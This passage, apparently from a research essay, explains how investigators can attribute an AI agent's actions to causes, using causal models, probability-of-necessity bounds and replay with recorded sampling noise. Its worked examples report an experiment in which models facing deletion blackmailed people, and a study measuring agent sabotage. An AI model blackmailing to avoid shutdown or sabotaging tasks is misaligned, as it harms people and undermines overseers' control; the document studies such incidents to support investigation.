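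McDonald is more reluctant to treat choosing an apt model as an art. That would be acceptable for causal explanation, which depends on what people want to know, but it threatens the idea that causation itself is independent of us. *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* argues that any analysis based on causal models makes causation a relation between a cause, an effect and something else. Investigators of an AI agent do not need to resolve this. They only need to report the variables and alternatives a verdict assumes, so that others can see whether a disagreement is about the facts or the model.

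### Same equations, different judgements

Another difficulty is that two cases can have the same equations but different causal judgements, as the bodyguard's antidote and the two refund commands do. McDonald calls such cases structural isomorphs, and Hall and Hitchcock drew attention to them in 2007. Hall pairs a case of preemption with what he calls a short circuit, in which an event both creates a threat and neutralises it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a short circuit, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps aside.

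For the preemption case, suppose that agent B sends a refund command only if agent A does not take the order. The two cases then match line by line:

| Variable | At the shop | On the hill | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A takes the order | The boulder falls | 1 |
| N | B is on duty | No other rock is falling | 1 |
| P := N ∧ ¬C | B sends the command | The hiker's spot stays clear | 0 |
| J := C | A sends the command | The hiker jumps aside | 1 |
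| E := P ∨ J | The shop pays | The hiker survives | 1 |

If we hold P at 0 and set C to 0, E becomes 0. On Halpern's definition, C is therefore a cause of E in both cases. That seems right at the shop, where the refund happened because A took the order. But few people would say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. If these judgements are correct, any other definition that uses only equations and values will also get one of the two cases wrong. A similar short circuit could occur in software if an agent's faulty command triggered an automatic check that blocked it. It would be odd to say that the command kept the customer's account in order.

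Many philosophers respond by adding information about what is normal. Asking whether the candidate cause was unusual is not enough, because a falling boulder is more unusual than an agent taking an order, yet people decline to call the boulder a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality condition excludes the boulder, because counting it as a cause would require imagining that nothing falls and the hiker's spot is still not clear. But if B is very reliable, the condition also wrongly excludes A, because counting A as a cause would require imagining that B is on duty and sends nothing.

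"Normal" also has several meanings. Halpern and Hitchcock list moral obligations, social conventions, what is typical of a kind, and statistical frequency. Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe describe a case that depends on a rule. Administrators are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. An administrator and a professor each take one, and later the dean has no pen to sign an important paper. It sounds much more natural to call the professor a cause than the administrator, although both did the same thing. With AI agents, these meanings can easily conflict. If an agent skips a required approval in nine runs out of ten, skipping it is statistically normal but still breaks a rule.

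McDonald argues in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that people who believe causation is independent of human norms have reason to resist this solution. Their alternative is to deny that one model is apt for both situations, and McDonald argues that the rule about partial mediators makes norms unnecessary. Tomasz Wysocki argues that adding normality does not solve the problem.

All these disputes rely on judgements about a small number of stories. Clark Glymour and colleagues challenged that method in 2010. McDonald's study reports that they used causal models to count the possible kinds of causal structure and found far more than philosophers had examined closely. Even a rule that determines one yes-or-no outcome from four yes-or-no causes can take 65,536 forms, each with 16 possible combinations of cause values. Many of these cases are trivial variants of each other, but an agent's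 run can have dozens of steps.

Examples are still useful despite the challenge, since one clear mistake is enough to refute a definition. But a definition that gives the right answer about Suzy, Billy and a bodyguard has passed very few tests, which is little reason to trust it on a long and unfamiliar run. Glymour and colleagues favour a more principled approach. Gebharter and Hüttemann doubt that this will work either, because general models leave out so much of what distinguishes one case from another.

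### Three views of how the levels are related

Even if a general model does not determine particular causes, the two levels may still be connected. Lewis and Hausman hold that general claims summarise particular ones. This view requires only one basic kind of causation, and it explains why evidence from individual cases supports a general claim.

Eells's plutonium example counts against the view that general causal claims summarise particular cases. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever done it, so there are no particular deaths to summarise. Similarly, a developer may know that a certain command would erase a database and block it before any agent has issued it. A defender of the view could include possible cases as well as actual ones, as Gebharter and Hüttemann do when they build a general graph. But we normally rely on a general law to know what would happen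 in a case that never occurs, which makes it less clear that the particular cases come first.

Hume and Mill, and later J. L. Mackie, Carl Hempel and Donald Davidson, held that particular causal claims are true partly because of general regularities or laws. This view explains how a cause differs from a coincidence. A single run of an agent contains only a series of events, and a regularity gives us a reason to connect two of them as cause and effect.

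The usual objection is that some causes go against the general pattern. In Deborah Rosen's example, a golfer hits a tree and the ball rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, although it generally doesn't have that effect. The relevant law may well concern balls that strike at exactly that speed and angle, but such a law is far more detailed than any model that researchers could estimate from many shots. Telling the three refund orders apart requires the same sort of detail.

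Eells treated the levels as independent and gave each its own probabilistic analysis. The plutonium and golf examples support him from opposite directions. However, if the levels were unrelated, it would be puzzling that general knowledge is so useful in particular cases. A doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer has some reason to suspect smoking when a smoker develops cancer. Eells can answer that claims at one level may be evidence for claims at the other even though neither level is more fundamental.

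Gebharter and Hüttemann's argument is compatible with all three views, because it concerns what we can infer. Even if particular causes fully determined the general model, different sets of particular causes could produce the same model, so we could not infer the particular causes from it. A general model can still rule out some causes. For example, the shop's graph has no path from B's command to A's, so an investigator of Monday's refund can conclude that B's command did not lead A to act.

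## What rates across many runs imply about one run

Rates can put limits on the probability that a given factor made the difference in a particular outcome, but they do not determine what caused it. Statisticians have worked out these limits mostly for lawsuits over drugs and tobacco, and the same arithmetic applies to an agent's runs.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish questions about the effects of causes (what will happen if we do something) from questions about the causes of effects (whether something brought about an outcome we have already seen). Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the 80 mg dose, and it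 found the particular claim unproven in both test cases.

This distinction is close to the one between types and tokens, but a question about the effects of causes can also concern a single case. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) describes a hypothetical trial in which headaches disappear within half an hour for 30 per cent of people who take aspirin and 12 per cent of people who don't. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. If she is similar to the people in the trial, those two rates are all she needs. If she has already taken the aspirin and her headache has gone, she may wonder whether the aspirin was responsible. She knows the outcome, so she no longer needs the rates to predict it. She needs to know whether the headache would have gone anyway, which nobody can observe.

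### Three probabilities

To make the question precise, we can give each run two potential outcomes. Y₁ is what would happen in the run with some factor present, and Y₀ is what would happen without it. Each is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not. X records whether the factor was actually present, and Y whether the behaviour actually occurred. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work with three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier:

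- The probability of necessity is P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). It is the probability that the behaviour would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). It is the probability that the behaviour would have occurred with the factor, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). It is the share of all runs in which the behaviour would occur with the factor but not without it.

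An investigator who wants to explain an incident needs the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the factor passes the but-for test. Like that test, it can miss a cause that had a backup. On Monday's order at the refund shop, agent A's command has a probability of necessity of zero, because B's command would have produced the same refund. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, makes the same point about smoking, which can cause a cancer that the smoker's genes would otherwise have caused. When backups are possible, the probability that a factor was an actual cause may be higher than its probability of necessity.

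### From two rates to an interval

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why AI models misbehave, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which models facing deletion blackmailed people. The prompt told the model to "analyze the situation you are in" and consider what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86 per cent of runs with this instruction, and in 18 per cent after the researchers removed it.

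Suppose one run had the instruction and ended in blackmail, and we want to know how likely it is that there would have been no blackmail without the instruction. If we could sort 100 runs by whether each would end in blackmail with the instruction and whether it would without it, the blackmail rates under the two conditions would give the totals but leave one number, c, unknown.

| | Blackmail with the instruction | No blackmail with it | Total |
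|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail without it | 86 − c | c − 68 | 18 |
| No blackmail without it | c | 82 − c | 82 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

None of these counts can be negative, so c is at least 68 and at most 82. The instruction is necessary in c of the 86 runs that end in blackmail when it is present. The probability of necessity is therefore between 68/86 (79 per cent) and 82/86 (95 per cent). The table also shows that the probability of sufficiency is at least 68/82 (83 per cent).

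The same reasoning works for any two rates. If p₁ is the rate with the factor, p₀ the rate without it and RR the ratio p₁/p₀, then

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

The lower bound holds because the factor must account for at least the excess, p₁ − p₀. The upper bound holds because the factor cannot be necessary in more runs than would lack the behaviour without it. The upper bound is below 1 only if the two rates sum to more than 1, as they narrowly do here.

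Dawid and Musio state two assumptions behind this result: the case in question resembles the cases used to calculate the rates, and whether the factor was present is unrelated to how the case would respond to it. Both are reasonable for a run from the experiment, since the researchers decided which prompts contained the instruction. They are much less reasonable for an incident at a company with its own prompts, tools and data.

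More runs would make the 86 and 18 per cent figures more precise but would not narrow the interval between the bounds. Each run either has the instruction or does not, so it shows only one of its two potential outcomes. That outcome adds information only about the table's totals, not the four cells inside.

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives a simple example of what rates leave undetermined about a single case. A medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds, and Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine helps two thirds of children and harms the rest, it certainly helped Ann. If it helps one third and makes no difference to the others, the chance that it helped Ann is only one half. Both possibilities produce the same overall rates, as in Pearl's clinical trial.

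More than one factor can have a high probability of necessity. If removing the threat of deletion had eliminated blackmail entirely, the threat's probability of necessity would have been 100 per cent, and the instruction's would still have been at least 79 per cent. These figures need not add up to 100 because they are not shares of responsibility.

### The doubling of risk

The interval is much wider for a factor with a modest effect on a rare behaviour. Suppose a factor raises the rate of sabotage from 2 to 3 per cent, roughly the effect that UK AISI's 12-factor study found for goal conflicts. Of every three runs that end in sabotage with the factor present, the factor was necessary in at least one and possibly all three, so the probability of necessity is between one third and 1.

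Courts have faced the same problem with toxic products. In a civil case, the claimant usually must show that causation is more probable than not. If exposure more than doubles the risk, RR is above 2 and the lower bound is above one half. Courts have often used this doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility, which Tian and Pearl describe as conservative if the comparison is free of confounding.

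As Dawid and colleagues point out, an RR below 2 means only that we can't be sure the probability of causation exceeds one half. Concluding that causation is improbable is a mistake, because it treats 1 − 1/RR as the probability itself when it is only a lower bound. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a version of this confusion as a common fallacy. The legal definition that paper uses also counts an exposure as a cause if it only made the outcome happen sooner. Rates measured at the end of a run can miss this effect completely. If an instruction led an agent to delete a file at step 5 instead of step 50, the share of runs with a deleted file would not change.

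Broadbent argues that the Supreme Court of South Korea made the opposite error. The court held that a link between smoking and lung cancer across a population did not necessarily show that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer if another risk factor might have been involved. Broadbent replies that this would be correct only if the law required certainty. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95 per cent.

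For rare misbehaviour by an agent, the upper bound on the probability that a factor made the difference in a given run is always 1. Rates from an experiment can therefore show that the factor probably made the difference, but never that it probably did not.

### Narrowing the interval

Further assumptions or other kinds of data can tighten the bounds. The simplest assumption is monotonicity, that the factor never prevents the outcome. In the blackmail table, this makes the upper right cell zero, so c is 68 and the probability of necessity is exactly 79 per cent. In general, the probability of necessity under monotonicity equals the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR.

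Monotonicity is hard to justify for a language model. An instruction to analyse the situation might lead to blackmail in most runs, but in a few it might help the model find a better option it would otherwise have missed. Even an apparently neutral factor can have effects in both directions, as filler text did in UK AISI's study.

**Covariates.** A covariate is a characteristic that is already settled before the factor takes effect, such as which version of a scenario a run uses. Suppose, to invent a case, that half the blackmail runs used each of two versions:

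| | Blackmail with the instruction | Blackmail without it | Instruction necessary, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100% | 36% | 64 |
| Version 2 | 72% | 0% | 72 |
| Average | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The averages are the same as before, but c is now known. In version 1, every run with the instruction ends in blackmail, so the instruction was necessary in the 64 per cent of runs that would not have ended that way without it. In version 2, no run ends in blackmail without the instruction, so it was necessary in every run that does. An investigator who doesn't know which version a particular run used now gets a single value instead of an interval: 68/86, or about 79 per cent. One who knows the version gets 64 per cent for version 1 and 100 per cent for version 2.

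In this example the covariate reduces the upper bound. Covariates can also raise the lower bound if the factor has opposite effects in different groups. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) gives an example in which a vaccine raises survival from 20 to 75 per cent among people of one ancestry and lowers it from 60 to 25 per cent among people of another. The pooled rates show that at least 10 per cent of people would survive only if vaccinated. Taking ancestry into account raises this lower bound to 27.5 per cent.

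Dividing the data too finely leaves too few cases in each group. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and ten million samples, in which only 529 of the 32,768 combinations appeared often enough to be useful. Deja's method instead learns a few groups that preserve the information relevant to bounding the probabilities of causation. In simulations with 1,500 cases and three hidden types of people, it narrowed the bounds 80 to 85 per cent as much as using all the characteristics together would have.

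Researchers who study agents have an advantage here because they can hold every characteristic of a prompt fixed by running it many times. The outcome may still vary because tokens are sampled randomly, and no ordinary covariate captures those random draws.

**Mediators.** A mediator is a variable through which the factor affects the outcome. Dawid and colleagues consider chains in which each step depends only on the one before. If we know the rates for each link but not what happened at each step in this case, we can lower only the upper bound. Observing the steps can help more, though often not by much. In the example of Ann's medicine, positive evidence at every step of an arbitrarily long chain of similar links raises the lower bound only from 50 to 58 per cent. No evidence from any chain could raise it above two thirds.

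Negative evidence can be conclusive. If an instruction could have affected the agent only by being read, and the agent never opened the file containing it, the instruction's probability of necessity is zero. Positive evidence is harder to use with agents because an instruction usually stays in the context after the agent has read it. The instruction can then affect a late action directly, so the agent's earlier reasoning is not the only path from the instruction to the action. Mueller and colleagues also derive bounds for mediators that carry only part of the effect, but these mediators reduce only the upper bound.

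Tian and Pearl illustrate how experiments can be combined with records of ordinary use, with invented figures for a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned at random | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The experiment alone gives a lower bound of 1 − 14/16, or 12.5 per cent, on the probability of necessity. Of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug. The experiment implies that 14 in 1,000, or 28 of these 2,000, would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among patients who avoided the drug account for all of these. So neither of the two patients who took the drug and died would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

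The general lower bound from combined data is (P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))) / P(X = 1, Y = 1), or zero if that is negative. The first and last probabilities come from the patients who chose for themselves, and the middle one from the experiment. For an agent, logs of ordinary use could supply the first and last, since operators choose which instructions to include, but the experiment would have to cover the same mix of tasks as the logs.

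The result is also sensitive to small changes in the measured rates when the outcome is rare. If the experiment's death rate without the drug were 14.5 per thousand instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

Recent work makes these methods more flexible. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) treat the probability of every combination of potential outcomes and covariates as an unknown, constrained by the available data. They then compute the smallest and largest values of the probability of interest that satisfy those constraints. The method doesn't require a complete causal graph, or data in which all the covariates appear together. Both this method and the one in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) allow more than two outcomes, which is useful for studying agents that can comply, refuse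 or ask for clarification.

### Is there a fact about what a random process would have done?

Everything so far assumes that each run has a definite Y₀, meaning that a run that ended in blackmail either would or would not have ended that way without the instruction. This is plausible for a patient, whose constitution is much the same with or without the drug. Tian and Pearl restrict some uses of their results to systems whose hidden conditions stay constant, and name quantum mechanics as the standard exception. If an agent's choices are truly random, there may be no fact about how the random draws would have come out with a different prompt.

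Dawid and Musio accept a version of this objection. To imagine an alternative case, we have to decide what it shares with the actual one, which they call "a matter of imagination rather than science". When American states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die early and so save money. Courts have usually rejected that defence. They compare the actual world with one in which people live exactly as long but in better health, and no data could show that this is the right comparison.

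*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) proposes carrying over none of the randomness from the actual run when asking what a language model would have done under a different prompt. On this proposal, the model would have drawn its answer afresh, so the probability of any alternative output is its usual rate under the other prompt. Runs without the instruction end without blackmail 82 per cent of the time, so a given blackmail run would have had an 82 per cent probability of ending without blackmail if the instruction had been absent.

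Computers calculate their "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value such as the time. One might therefore reply that the model would have given a definite output under a different prompt, and that software that recorded those numbers could recover it. Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. The most likely output under a different prompt might change if someone had run the model on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, which is not what people mean when they ask about the effect of a prompt.

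Beckers's proposal is simple, and anyone with access to the model can apply it, but it works poorly for rare behaviour. If a run ends in sabotage with the factor that raises the rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the probability that there would have been no sabotage without the factor is 98 per cent. For an extra comma in the prompt that leaves the rate at 3 per cent, the corresponding probability is 97 per cent. Both figures are high mainly because sabotage is rare, so neither is much use for attributing a particular act of sabotage to something in the prompt.

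The bounds still hold despite the objection. However much randomness we carry over to the imagined case, the result must lie between them as long as it respects the two measured rates. For someone who denies that there is a hidden fact about each run, the interval describes how much the answer depends on the amount of randomness carried over. This amount makes little difference in the blackmail experiment, where every answer is between 79 and 95 per cent. For the factor that raises sabotage from 2 to 3 per cent, the answer is 33 per cent under monotonicity and 98 per cent with fresh draws, and both fit the observed rates exactly.

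## Replaying a run with the same randomness

We can get a single answer instead of an interval by changing the customer's message and rerunning the agent with all the random numbers from the original run. However, that answer depends on software details that don't affect how often the agent takes any given action.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often known as the ladder of causation:

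- Association is about what we learn from observing. How often does the refund shop pay when agent A is silent?
- Intervention is about what happens if we act. How often would the shop pay if it blocked A?
- Counterfactuals are about a case that has already happened. On this order, where A sent the command, would the shop have paid if A had not?

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Answers at a higher level determine those below. If we knew how every individual case would turn out with and without an intervention, we could count the cases to get the rate of each outcome. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as an intervention that changes nothing, so answers about interventions include answers about observation.

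The reverse does not hold in general. Pearl's clinical trial was consistent with two different fates for Joe, no matter how many patients took part. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about text. Two accounts of how a language model picks its words can predict the same effect for every intervention but differ on how a particular sentence would have read.

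Unlike those who put counterfactuals at the top of a ladder, Park and colleagues treat them as independent of interventions, because we can also imagine alternatives in which nobody intervenes. If a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam, we can ask whether they would have passed if we had forced them to attend, or if we had merely seen them attend. An investigator who edits an agent's input is asking the first kind of question.

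### Infer, change, recompute

A structural causal model answers such a question in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous terms from what happened.
2. Action: set the suspected cause to a different value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, keeping the inferred terms.

Suppose agent A handles an order alone and can refund it, refuse, or escalate it to a human. Given the customer's actual message, A refunds with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and escalates with probability 0.2. With a changed message, these probabilities would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A refunded the order, and the shop wants to know whether A would have refused if it had received the changed message.

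The software could make this choice by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the options in a fixed order and drawing a random number in that range. If the order is refund, refuse, escalate, a number below 0.5 gives a refund, one from 0.5 to 0.8 a refusal, and anything higher an escalation. Since A refunded, the number was below 0.5 (abduction). Changing the message moves the boundaries to 0.3 and 0.8 (action). A number below 0.3 would still give a refund, but one between 0.3 and 0.5 would now give a refusal (prediction). The probability that A would have refused is therefore 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

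Now suppose the software lists escalate before refuse. With the changed message, a number between 0.3 and 0.5 gives an escalation, and only a number above 0.5 gives a refusal. We know the number was below 0.5, so the probability that A would have refused is 0.

If the software had recorded the number, we would not need a probability. For example, if the number was 0.42, A would certainly have refused under the first ordering and escalated under the second.

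### Gumbel-max sampling

Another method gives each option a random number of its own. Gumbel-max sampling takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a random number g, and chooses the option with the highest total:

choice = the option i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each option wins with exactly its own probability. The table shows one possible draw for agent A.

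| Option | Noise | Total, actual message | Total, changed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.9 | **0.21** | −0.30 |
| Refuse | 1.1 | −0.10 | **0.41** |
| Escalate | −0.2 | −1.81 | −1.81 |

With this noise, A refunds the order but would have refused if the message had been changed. If we know only that A refunded, we have to average over all the noise that could have led to the refund, which gives a probability of one third that A would have refused given the changed message.

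| How the software chooses | Refund again | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, refuse listed before escalate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One number, escalate listed before refuse | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Any method, with a fresh draw | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

All these methods produce the same rates for both messages, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish the methods. The rates alone would be consistent with any probability of refusal from 0 to 1.

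Gumbel-max sampling is counterfactually stable, meaning that the choice can switch to another option only if that option's probability has grown relative to that of the option originally chosen. The sampler picks the option with the highest total of log probability and random noise. Since the replay keeps the noise the same, the chosen option's lead over another option changes by log(p′/p) for the chosen option minus log(p′/p) for the other, where p is the original probability and p′ is the new one. If the chosen option's probability grew by at least as large a factor as the other's, the lead cannot shrink.

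Using a single random number to choose the action can violate stability. Suppose A had refused, and the changed message gave probabilities of 0.1 for refunding, 0.6 for refusing and 0.3 for escalating. Refusing has become twice as likely and escalating only one and a half times as likely, so stability requires A to refuse again. But if the actions are ordered refund, refuse, escalate, numbers between 0.7 and 0.8 now lead to an escalation, and a third of the original refusals came from that range.

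Stability is attractive, but it doesn't settle the original question. The changed message makes a refund less likely relative to both other options, so stability permits a switch to either, and all three samplers satisfy it. There is also some doubt about the principle itself. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) adopts it but reports an objection by Haugh and Singal that it needs justification from knowledge of the particular application and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

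### Rewriting a text with its original noise

A language model makes a choice like A's for every text token it writes, choosing from its whole vocabulary. To reuse the noise, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position in the text, which takes far less memory than saving a number for every entry in the vocabulary. Restarting the generator from the same seed would not be enough, because if we edited a response halfway through and regenerated the rest, the new text would begin with the random numbers used at the start of the old one.

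The researchers first had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, loses everything and sails away in sorrow. They then changed the name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story departed from the original after a few words, but with the original noise it repeated the next sentence exactly and then gave Maeve a happy ending, in which the captain recovers a lost love. A larger test used 2,000 questions people had asked chatbots, with two edits to each answer. Across two models and a range of sampling settings, reusing the noise kept the rewritten text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

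The researchers also used this method to look for bias. They had Llama 3 invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The edits revealed this difference even though the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical. Rerunning the same edits many times with fresh noise would also reveal an average effect, so the original noise is needed only to say how a particular record would have changed.

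Ravfogel and colleagues give an algorithm for texts whose noise was not saved. For each position, it draws a winning total for the text token that actually appeared, then draws noise for every other vocabulary entry, constrained so that the entry's total is lower. Many sets of noise meet this constraint, so the algorithm produces a sample of possible counterfactuals rather than a single answer.

They also used the replay method to ask how a text would have read if the model had been different. In one test, they edited a single fact in the model, moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Such an edit should not change unrelated sentences. On 500 texts that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, it changed about 10 to 15 per cent of the text, less than the broader interventions they tried. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions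 moved it to Rome, and many of these also changed other details. In one, the museum's founder became a pope and its founding date moved by two centuries.

Later work also used shared noise to compare models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) ran different models on the same random numbers, so that no model could do better by luck. On standard tests, this reached the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples. When a judge compared pairs of answers, however, sharing the noise changed how often one model beat another, and the paper proves that it can change the ranking of three or more models even with unlimited data. Sharing noise does not change how often each model gives each answer, only which answers are compared with each other. As with agent A, the rates for each condition did not determine how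 the outcomes were paired.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) inferred noise from student essays and reused it to write improved versions that stayed close to the originals. This is useful for teaching, but investigators should be cautious about interpreting the inferred noise. It cannot be what produced the essays, because no language model wrote them. The algorithm will find suitable noise for any text and any model, so finding it is not evidence that the model produced the text that way.

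### Does the deployed sampler settle the answer?

The choice between samplers is arguably a factual question rather than a philosophical one, because the shop's software uses one of them and we can look up which. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software, including the widely used vLLM, uses Gumbel-max sampling because it is more efficient on graphics processors. It gives Hugging Face's software as an example of the single-number method. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe the default sampler in PyTorch, the library on which Hugging Face's software usually runs, as Gumbel-max. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so an investigator would have to read the code of the version that was running.

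The code and the random numbers determine what this computer would have produced from a different message. It is less clear that this is what the shop wants to know. Suppose two shops run the same model with the same instructions, but one shop's software lists "refuse" first and the other's lists "escalate" first. Both agents refund an order after drawing 0.42. With the changed message and the same draw, one would have refused and the other would have escalated, although their policies are identical. This difference matters if the shop wants to reconstruct a particular machine's behaviour. But if it wants to know what the message contributed to the agent's decision, the order of the list seems as irrelevant as the day of the week in Beckers's objection.

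Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise on different grounds, citing as precedent a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In that model, each option has a score that varies at random, and the person chooses the option with the highest score. The paper also discusses alternatives. Precedent is a reasonable basis for choosing a convention, but it does not show that other conventions give false answers.

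### When the two texts diverge

Even with the right sampler and the recorded noise, we need a rule for matching the noise to the new choices. The usual rule matches by position, so the fortieth text token of the new version gets the noise recorded for the fortieth in the original. This works while the texts match. But if the new version has one extra text token near the start, every token after it gets the noise recorded for the next token in the original. If the new version is longer than the original, the software has to draw new noise for the remainder.

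Small differences also accumulate as the text goes on. With this noise, Captain Maeve's story would not have ended sadly without the name Lyra, so the name passes the but-for test as a cause of the sad ending. But Chatzi and colleagues also got different stories when they renamed the ship or deleted the word "trusty". When a run is long, almost any word in the input could pass the test. An investigator who finds that an agent would not have sent a refund without a certain sentence should therefore check how often trivial edits also prevent the refund. That check requires many runs, so the investigator is again relying on rates, which replay was meant to go beyond.

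Reusing the noise can also mislead when the same text token means something else in the new situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, and in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise favours "2" because the agent chose "2" before, which makes a cautious agent appear reckless. If the new scene has more options than the old one, there is no noise to reuse for the extra options.

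Their method carries over the meaning of the action instead of its wording. The analyst defines a variable, such as whether the agent acts cautiously, infers the noise behind it, and works out its value in the new situation. The method then uses the model's ordinary probabilities to pick an action that fits that value. It needs only samples of the model's output, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. In one test, GPT2-XL wrote short biographies and the researchers altered how it represented gender. The most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with this method and in 40 per cent when they reused the noise word by word.

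That result shows that the method preserves what it was set up to preserve. No experiment could show that the person in the biography would have kept the same profession, because there is no independent record of the right answer. For agent A, an analyst who carries over "was generous to the customer" might get a different answer from one who carries over "followed the refund policy", though both phrases describe the same refund.

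### Obstacles to exact replay

Recording the random numbers does not guarantee that the model will compute the same probabilities next time. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared server the order often depends on how many other requests are in progress. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

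Engineers can remove most of this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab made the calculation independent of the number of requests and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a smaller model. This reduced the amount of text the system could produce by about 61.5 per cent, though another team later brought the reduction down to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing exact repetition only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. However, an operator rarely knows in advance which run will end in an incident, so selective enforcement may miss it. The hardware also has to match. *EigenAI* (2026) found no differences in 10,000 runs on one type of graphics processor but small differences between two types.

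Without such measures, replay is close but inexact. When Karvonen and colleagues shared the random seed between two systems, over 98 per cent of text tokens matched. They compared each text token given the original text up to that point, so an early mismatch could not affect later ones, as it can when a whole text is regenerated. If each text token independently had a 98 per cent chance of matching, a passage of 100 would match throughout only about 13 per cent of the time. An investigator could mistake a rounding difference for an effect of the changed message. Replaying the run with the original message first would give some idea of how often rounding differences alone change the text.

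Closed models are also harder for outsiders to replay, because their developers publish neither the weights nor the random numbers. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that some leading models may not let users adjust the randomness of sampling. It reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed reproduced its output exactly. Developers also update the models they host, and *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that rerunning a prompt a month later is "a new experiment". The developer could in principle replay a run that its customers cannot, if it kept the old model and recorded the random numbers.

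An agent's tools are harder to reproduce than its random numbers, and repeating an action can do harm. For example, investigators should not send the police another tip to test a theory about the Philadelphia one. They can instead feed the agent recorded responses from its tools, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different requests the second time. If the changed message leads agent A to look up a delivery it did not check in the original run, the record contains no response to that request.

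Replay works best for changes that come after the agent's decision. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that takes chosen steps of a run from the record and executes the others with new code. In one of its six test incidents, a refund tool paid out an amount based on the order number. The system took the agent's original request from the record, ran the tool with a new cap on refunds, and confirmed that the cap would have blocked the payment. The agent made its request before the cap applied, so the result doesn't depend on how the software samples.

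All six tests gave the expected results, but Chawla and Koul used simulated models that always respond the same way. The system also relies on each recorded step depending only on its recorded inputs, which isn't true of a step that reads a clock or a database. It stops with an error if a recorded step runs more or fewer times than before, which could easily happen if an agent retried a refused refund.

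## Finding the step or agent that caused a failed run

Engineers who want to know why an agent failed usually have a log of the run but not the random numbers needed to replay it exactly. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the step or agent that caused the failure.

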